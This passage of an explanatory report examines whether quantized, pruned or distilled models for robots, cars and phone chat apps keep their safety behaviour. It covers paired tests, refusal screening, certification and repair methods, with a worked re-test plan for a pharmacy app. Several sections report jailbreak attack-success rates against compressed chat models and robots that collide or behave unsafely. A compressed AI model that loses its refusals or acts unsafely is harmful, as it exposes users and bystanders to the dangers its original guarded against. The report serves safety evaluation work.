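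The compression saved very little time. Rounding the small actor to 8 bits cut its computing time from 19.4 to 12.9 microseconds, and a car at 20 m/s moves only about a tenth of a millimetre in the time saved. The 16-bit version was 26% slower than the 32-bit one on the test processor. Most of the system's computing time goes into interpreting the images, a step that Irfan and colleagues did not change.

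Eight runs per task are also few, since a version that fails 30% of the time would still complete all eight about 6% of the time. The experiment covers one policy in one simulator, and larger networks may respond differently to rounding. The result is good evidence that a later compression step can undo a successful repair, but it can't show how often this happens in real cars. The actor might also be small enough for the formal certificates discussed in the next section.

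### Compressed robot policies

Vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, often have billions of parameters. Results for them are therefore more relevant to commercial robots than results for a network of 6,210 parameters.

*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested quantized copies of four such models in more than 180,000 simulated runs. The runs used LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for robot arms, and LIBERO-plus, which alters details such as the lighting, camera angle and wording. The paper compared each copy with its original on the same tasks and in the same software. The table gives the change in success rate for some of the copies, in percentage points.

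| Model and method | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain 4-bit rounding | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 4-bit | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant, 3-bit | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant, 4-bit | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA, 4-bit | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ, 4-bit | −0.7 | −4.3 |

At 4 bits, plain rounding did at least as well as ActQuant and QuantVLA, two methods designed for robots. *ActQuant* (2026) reports that a 3-bit copy of π0.5 succeeded in 75.0% of trials on a real robot arm, compared with 77.5% for the original. This small loss doesn't contradict the simulation results, because the real tasks didn't include the same deliberate changes in conditions.

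Changing the tasks lowered success more than compression did. The original GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 93.0% of standard tasks and 78.2% of altered ones, while its compressed QuantVLA copy succeeded in 74.0% of the altered ones. Altering the tasks accounts for 14.8 points of the 19-point drop from 93.0% to 74.0% (the profile effect). Compression accounts for the other 4.2 points (the design effect), which are all a buyer would recover by restoring the original weights.

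Action similarity was misleading here too. The AWQ copy of π0.5 differed from the original's actions by 3.6% on recorded images and lost essentially nothing on the altered tasks. ActQuant's 4-bit copy differed slightly less, by 3.3%, but lost 2.3 points. One AWQ build also crashed because a single image produced a number too large for its 16-bit format, a problem that had not shown up in its average action error.

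Quantized robot models can also react more slowly than their originals. Bukhari and colleagues timed quantized copies of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and on Nvidia's H100 every copy was slower than its original. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, 4-bit copies took up to 1.93 times as long. Some copies ran 4% to 14% faster, but only on Nvidia's L4 chip.

Smaller weights speed up a chat model mainly during decoding. π0.5 reads its images and instruction in one pass, as a chat model does during prefill, so arithmetic limits its speed. The software also has to convert the compressed weights back before using them. Most of the model's computing time on the chip goes to a smaller part that plans the movement, which these compression methods left at 16 bits. Even if the compressed layers had taken no time, the whole model would have been only 1.09 times as fast. Compiling the uncompressed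 model into more efficient instructions made it 3.8 times as fast.

A quantized copy could match its original's success rate in a simulator that pauses until the model responds, but still respond too late on a real robot. A company with enough memory to run the original might get a faster robot by improving the software instead of quantizing the weights.

Pruning has done more damage. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the 2:4 pattern to remove half the weights from three robot models. OpenVLA and WorldVLA control robot arms, and NaVILA steers legged robots through buildings. They counted an episode as unsafe if the robot collided with something, moved an object dangerously or broke another safety rule. The table gives the results for OpenVLA and NaVILA.

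| Model and pruning method | Success | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA, smallest weights removed | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA, Wanda | 0.0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA, original | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA, smallest weights removed | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| NaVILA, Wanda | 0.0% | 46.0% |

The pruned robots had lost the ability to do their tasks, but could still hit things. Jabbour and colleagues repaired the models without more training by adding a small correction to each pruned layer:

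output = W_pruned x + A(Bᵀx)

A and B are narrow matrices that hold the most important part of what pruning removed. The correction restored NaVILA's success to 44%, with slightly fewer unsafe episodes than the original. Across the two robot-arm models, it brought unsafe episodes to within 1.5 percentage points of the originals, but average success reached only 40.4%. Compression did reduce the delay for OpenVLA, whose corrected version took 537 milliseconds per decision on Nvidia's Thor, compared with 797 for the original.

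How developers choose what to prune also matters. Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) report in *PruneCheck* that pruning based on an importance score calculated without running the robot reduced success from 100% to 0% on one set of tasks. When they chose the cuts by having each version perform the same tasks, the pruned robot succeeded in 91.8% of 500 runs, compared with 93.0% for the original.

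### Successful runs that aren't safe

Most robot studies report only success rates, but a successful run can still include dangerous behaviour. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and colleagues, 2026) examined six systems that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. In 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs, the robot touched an obstacle and slid along it. When the simulator made obstacles block the robot instead, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 points. A separate collision guard then cut the number of steps with collisions by 62% to 98% and improved success, which supports the case for protections outside the model. A robot running a compressed model could keep its success rate but collide more often, and a developer would have to count collisions to find out.

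The software that checks whether a run succeeded can also favour the wrong model. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven robot benchmarks after noticing that some approximate, faster versions seemed to outperform their originals. In one task, a robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. A faster version knocked the bottle off the table, and the software counted a success because the bottle happened to roll into the right area. Once the researchers required the gripper to be above the bin first, the faster version's score fell from 28% to 22%, while the original stayed at 24%.

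### Large driving models and the ones in the car

Companies building self-driving cars usually can't put their largest models on board. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model with a 2-billion-parameter reasoning component. On NVIDIA's car computer, the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a planned path. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 3.2 to 3.8 metres in that time. The model writes out its reasoning only in scenes it classifies as needing it. This saves time on routine roads, but designers also need to know the delay in the unusual scenes that call for reasoning.

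Nvidia trained the model further in a simulator where its actions affected what happened next, and reports 48.9% better driving performance than the best version without this training. The smaller model's safety therefore depends partly on training that a larger parent model may not have had. Nvidia also says that moving a model into a vehicle requires validating it on the target hardware.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by Alphabet's driverless-car company Waymo, describes how the company trains large teacher models to drive, then distils them into smaller students for the car. Waymo used Google's general-purpose Gemini to train one part of the underlying model, which interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. It gives the student a structure similar to the large model's to make distillation more effective, and says that the student retains the large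 model's superior performance. The post includes no figures comparing how teacher and student drive.

Waymo uses a separate layer in the car to check every planned path, rather than relying on a compressed model's similarity to its original for safety. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. Waymo also tests its automated driver in closed-loop simulation, because traffic in a replayed recording doesn't react when the car swerves or brakes. It releases an improved driver only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

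Delay is part of the hardware design too. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says that the car makes its driving decisions entirely on board, within milliseconds, and that the company has shortened the time between capturing an image and acting on it. The car's computer has two units, and either can take over if the other fails. Waymo developed its own chip alongside its sensors and models, partly to improve quantization. The company shows the delay in a chart but gives no figure in the text, so outsiders can't use it in a braking calculation.

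This approach is closest to treating safety as a property of the whole system, while also testing the driving model directly. Its weakness is that the driver, the simulator and the AI critic that looks for bad driving all come from the same foundation model. If that model represents a rare kind of vehicle incorrectly, the student may drive badly around it, the simulator may portray it wrongly and the critic may fail to flag the problem. Driving on real roads can expose such errors because other people's behaviour doesn't depend on Waymo's model. By the time of its 2025 post, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That record is much stronger evidence about the finished car than a comparison of student and teacher would be, but Waymo has to decide whether to deploy each new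 student before that student has a comparable record.

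## Whether preservation can be shown without repeating the whole evaluation

Nobody can wait for a compressed copy to build up years of safe use before approving it, and repeating every test on every copy is expensive. Paired tests, quick screening scores and mathematical proofs can each replace part of the repeated testing. A developer can also try to prevent safety losses by compressing the model in a way meant to protect its refusals.

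### Testing for preservation instead of for a difference

Suppose a parent and its copy are given the same 100 harmful requests. The copy answers 10 that the parent refused and refuses 5 that the parent answered, so its refusal rate is 5 percentage points lower. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.30), but the data are compatible with a drop of up to 11 points. A result of "no significant difference" here mostly reflects that 100 prompts are too few to tell whether the copy kept the parent's refusal rate.

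To show preservation, the tester assumes the copy is worse by at least the margin m and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. Kaya's equivalence standard is stricter because it also requires evidence that the copy is not better by more than m. Kadadekar ran no formal test of either kind and describes the study's percentage-point limits as practical tolerances.

The number of prompts depends on m and on d, the share of prompts whose label differs between the two models. Each prompt counts as −1 if the copy loses a refusal, +1 if it gains one and 0 otherwise. If the true losses and gains balance, the average over n prompts has a standard error of √(d/n). Two requirements then set n:

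- A copy that is exactly m worse should pass only 5% of the time, so the measured change must lie at least 1.645 standard errors above −m.
- A copy that is truly unchanged should pass 80% of the time, which takes another 0.842 standard errors.

So m has to equal about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 6.18 d / m²

| Labels that differ (d) | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
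| 3% | 74 prompts | 210 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 250 | 690 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 490 | 1,400 | 12,400 |

With 300-token answers at the warm iPhone's 23.7 tokens a second, 250 prompts take a little under an hour and 6,200 take about 22 hours. Most of the testing time comes from requiring a tight margin. A copy with a real loss also needs more prompts, because the number needed depends on the distance between that loss and the margin. With d at 10%, a copy that has lost 2 points needs about 690 prompts to pass with a 5-point margin.

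Nobody knows d before running the copy, and it isn't zero even when the weights are identical. Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, ran the same 8-bit file of a small Qwen model on a phone and on a server. Of 180 questions on knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, 9 got a different pass or fail. Shekar and colleagues attribute this to the two processors doing the same arithmetic in a different order. The phone missed 6 questions that the server got right and got 3 that the server missed, a loss of 1.7 points. By the method above, the true loss is probably below 4.4 points, so these questions are enough for a 5-point margin but not for a 3-point one. (They measure ability, but the calculation is the same for refusals.)

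Testing several properties makes passing harder. If a copy has preserved five properties and each test has 80% power, the copy passes all five only about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. A company that wants a reasonable chance of approving a good copy therefore needs more prompts per test than the table gives.

A test record with no failures is weaker evidence against rare but serious failures than people tend to think. If a model fails at rate q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q of roughly 3/n. After 250 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be 1.2%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 prompts without a failure. The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of ten requests don't count as 3,000 trials.

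### Screening builds by how they refuse

Kadadekar designed a score for deciding which builds need direct safety tests. It uses the pattern described earlier, that builds which lose many refusals also tend to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The score, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, compares four features of a copy's refusals with those of its parent:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
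- the rate of distinct openings
- how evenly the refusals are spread over the different openings
- their average length.

The formula is

score = Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, scaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight wᵢ is larger for features whose changes tracked the loss of refusals more closely. With equal weights of 0.25 and scaled changes of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score is 0.15. Kadadekar sends any build that scores 0.10 or more to direct testing.

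Of 45 compressed builds, 22 reached that cutoff, including all ten that kept all or nearly all of their quality but whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Direct tests could have been skipped for the other 23. The rate of distinct openings alone worked almost as well, identifying nine of the ten.

Kadadekar set the scaling, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds on which the score was tested. Kadadekar then left out one build at a time and recalculated the scaling and weights from the other 44, keeping the same features and cutoff. The score still flagged all ten. But those ten builds come from only five models, so the calibration data always included other builds of the same model. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder and more useful test. Even if new builds resembled these, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. Kadadekar says that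 anyone using different software should recalibrate the score, and that a low score doesn't certify a build as safe.

The score also saves less than it first appears to, because the tester has to collect refusals from the copy to calculate it and could count them at the same time. Measurements taken inside the model would avoid the need to collect refusals, but the ones Kadadekar tried, such as how uncertain the model is about its first token, didn't separate the dangerous builds from the others.

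### Proving a limit on the difference

A proof can cover every input in a region, including ones that nobody has tried. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, present a tool that compares an original network f with a compressed one, f′. The user picks a tolerance ε and a required share γ, and the tool tries to guarantee that

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε

for at least a share γ of the inputs x in a region. It can also find the largest region around a given input where this holds.

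SimCert analyzes both networks together and tracks the difference between them. If the weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10 and the input is between 0 and 1, the original output lies between 0 and 0.12 and the copy's between 0 and 0.10. From those two ranges alone, one could conclude only that the difference lies between −0.10 and 0.12. Multiplying the input by the difference in weights, 0.02, shows that it lies between 0 and 0.02. SimCert does this layer by layer, filling in zeros where pruning has removed a neuron so that the two networks still line up.

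Li and colleagues tested it on three standard benchmarks:

- ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons
- networks that read handwritten digits (MNIST)
- a pruned network that recognises objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

For the photographs, the test let 30 random pixels vary and measured how much the brightness of each could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee failed. PROVEN is an earlier method that ignores how much the difference between the networks usually varies.

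| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | Guarantee for all inputs | PROVEN, 99.99% of inputs | SimCert, 99.99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The tolerance loosens as pruning increases, so the rows don't show that heavier pruning is nearly harmless.

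A guarantee like this can be useful for a controller because the copy must choose the same action as the original whenever the original's chosen action leads every other by more than 2ε. But γ measures a share of all possible inputs, and the inputs a car or aircraft receives are not spread evenly over them. The exceptions could include the situations that matter most. Even with evenly spread inputs, a controller that makes 20 decisions a second would encounter about seven exceptions an hour under a guarantee covering 99.99% of inputs.

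The guarantees can also greatly understate how similar a copy is to the original. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, SimCert guarantees similarity for 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for the older method, but a direct calculation from the same limits gives about 78%. A copy may therefore fail to get a certificate even if it is similar enough to the original.

A proof about a quantized network also depends on the exact arithmetic the network uses. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that a quantized network's robustness (whether small changes to the input leave its answer the same) doesn't necessarily improve steadily as the number of bits rises. For example, suppose a network answers correctly only if a certain weight is at least 0.28, and the original weight is 0.30. Rounding to the nearest half gives 0.5, which is high enough. Rounding to the nearest quarter or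 eighth gives 0.25, which is too low, but rounding to the nearest sixteenth gives 0.3125, which is high enough again. So a proof for the 4-bit copy doesn't cover the 6-bit copy, or the other way round.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in 2021 that verifying a quantized network exactly, with all its rounding, is PSPACE-hard. Theorists generally believe that such problems are harder than verifying a network with perfect arithmetic. SimCert avoids some of this difficulty by modelling the changed weights but not the rounding of intermediate results on the chip.

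Language models add further obstacles. SimCert handles feedforward networks, but Li and colleagues leave transformers, the design behind most language models, to future work. In a transformer, attention multiplies activations by one another, which makes the limits harder to calculate and usually looser. Size is also an obstacle. Adding one layer to the digit network roughly halved the region that SimCert could certify, and a phone's chat model may have 8 billion weights, compared with roughly 20 million in the photograph network. One changed token can also alter everything a chat model writes after it. Finally, "refuses to help with a poisoning" has no agreed mathematical definition, so it isn't clear what the proof would have to establish.

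The small driving network in Irfan and colleagues' experiment is a more realistic candidate for certification. A certificate could establish a limit on how far the copy's steering differs from the original's in a single decision. To establish a limit on how far the car drifts, engineers would also have to prove that the car keeps correcting its course.

### Compression meant to protect refusals

Developers can also try to prevent the damage or repair it. The methods below act at different stages, and their results come from different tests, so the table doesn't rank them. Lower scores are better except on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

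| Method and model | Measure | Original | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe, Llama-2-7B-Chat, 4-bit | Successful attacks | 0.3% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Contrastive loss, Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | SafetyBench | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Contrastive loss, Qwen2-7B, 4-bit | SafetyBench | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Q-realign, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned, then 8-bit | Harmful score | not given | 60.4% | 5.8% |
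| Zeroth-order refinement, Llama 3 8B, 4-bit | Successful attacks | 10.7% | 21.0% | 9.0% |

Q-resafe repairs a copy of a model after compression. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the copy, treat the original's reply as the better one, and train the copy to prefer it. By default, they update the 60% of weights that seem to matter most for safety, judged by how strongly a small change in each would affect the loss. Updating all the weights took 2.1 hours instead of 1.2 and left attack success about the same, at 1.6%, while updating 20% left it at 13.9%.

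AWQ copies don't get the training, and their important weights stay at 16 bits. If the default of 60% of weights applies there too, the weights average 11.2 bits, and an 8-billion-weight model would need about 11 GB, which defeats the purpose of shrinking it to run on a phone.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change the compression itself. Their method uses two reference models: the finished chat model, and the same model before it learned to follow instructions and refuse. It adjusts the weights before rounding to make this quantity small:

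loss = KL(chat ‖ copy) − α · KL(earlier model ‖ copy)

The first term pulls the copy towards the chat model's probabilities for its 500 most likely next tokens. The second pushes the copy away from the earlier model on the 500 tokens where the chat model and the earlier model differ most. If the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% and the earlier model gives it 5%, the second term helps keep the copy's probability from falling back towards 5%. The method needs no harmful requests, because the calibration text is 128 samples from Wikipedia. But it does need the earlier model, which many developers don't release.

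The gain of 2.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B probably overstates the benefit, because Wee and colleagues compared settings such as α on the same model and test. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen2-7B, the gains over the best other method were 0.8 and 0.3 points. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions, so if a tenth of the answers differ between two copies of a model, chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.3 points. The average can also rise while a category gets worse, as on Llama 2 7B, where the score for ethics and morality fell from 47.1% to 43.3%.

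Q-realign, the rounding method described earlier, mainly repairs damage from fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues repaired a 7-billion-weight model in about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Their main results cover harmful replies and task accuracy, but not whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests that sound harmful. This is a risk because the method pushes the activations for harmful and harmless requests apart.

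It is also possible to strengthen the original before anyone compresses it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, first give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then move the weights a little in a random direction v, and by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compare the losses:

step ∝ −[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

θ stands for the weights, L for the safety loss and β for the size of the nudge. This favours weights whose neighbours are also safe, so rounding should do less harm.

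The ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, lowering attack success on the 4-bit copy from 21.0% to 9.0%. The extra refinement didn't change that rate as scored by the main judge, although two other measures improved. The refinement helped more when the activations also had 4 bits. In that case, the training lowered attack success from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the refinement lowered it further to 12.3%.

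A repair is more convincing if it also works on harms the developer didn't tune it for. Liu and colleagues come closest to showing this, because they trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on another, HarmBench. Chen and colleagues tested Q-resafe on AdvBench, which was a fair test on new material when the patching prompts were harmless conversations. In their two other settings, the patching examples came from AdvBench itself, and attacks still succeeded about 14% of the time after the repair. Tan and colleagues also used AdvBench requests throughout their main tests. Wee and colleagues tested seven kinds of harm, but mostly through exam questions.

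None of these main results shows what happens to stereotypes in long answers, which refusal tests can miss. A repaired copy is also a new build with its own changes, so it still needs a paired test, although repair can raise its chance of passing.

### A re-test plan for one build

The pharmacy from the earlier example wants to put a 4-bit copy of a chat model into its phone app. It has changed the number format but not trained the model further. If the original model was well below the threshold for biological weapons, the pharmacy can reasonably rely on the developer's evaluation for that risk, but not for refusals or bias.

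The pharmacy records the file's checksum, the software version and the settings, and rents a server to run the parent model. A pharmacist writes prompts based on customers' questions. The pharmacy then sets a margin for each property according to how bad a failure would be, and guesses d from published experiments.

| Property | Margin | Assumed d | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with overdoses and poisoning | 1 point | 5% | 3,090 |
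| Refusing other harmful requests, including disguised ones | 3 points | 10% | 690 |
| Answering harmless questions | 3 points | 5% | 340 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in open-ended advice | 5 points | 20% | 490 |

That is about 4,600 prompts, or 16 hours on one phone at the speed used above. Judging the answers takes extra time, and a person should check a sample.

The pharmacy can run the evaluation in stages, starting with 250 of the overdose prompts. The parent refuses 230 of them and the copy refuses 212. The copy answers 25 that the parent refused and refuses 7 that the parent answered. Its refusal rate is 7.2 points lower, and the true drop is very probably at least 3.5 points, so the copy has failed the 1-point margin and the pharmacy can stop. Stopping early because of a failure is safe, but stopping early because the results look good would let more bad copies through unless the pharmacy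 used a stricter standard.

Next it tests a Q4_K_M copy on new prompts, since that format did better in the experiments described earlier. Even with new prompts each time, if a company tried ten copies that were all exactly 1 point worse, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck. The final candidate should therefore pass once more on prompts that were not used to choose or repair it.

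Suppose that, out of 3,090 overdose prompts, the new copy answers 40 that its parent refused and refuses 35 that its parent answered. The measured drop in its refusal rate is 0.2 percentage points, with an upper limit of 0.6, so it passes. But the parent answers 8% of these requests, and so does a faithful copy. The pharmacy therefore adds a filter and sends the same prompts through the finished app. If no harmful answer gets through, the app's failure rate on requests like these is probably below 0.1%. If several do, the pharmacy needs a better filter or a different model, however well the copy matches its parent.

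When the runtime software changes, the pharmacy can rerun a fixed set of 250 prompts and compare the new labels with the old ones. If 2 labels differ, the refusal rate on that set has moved by at most 0.8 points, and the pharmacy can reasonably keep the earlier results. If 30 differ, it repeats the paired tests. If it fine-tunes the model on customers' questions, it redoes the whole table and checks whether the training has added any dangerous knowledge.
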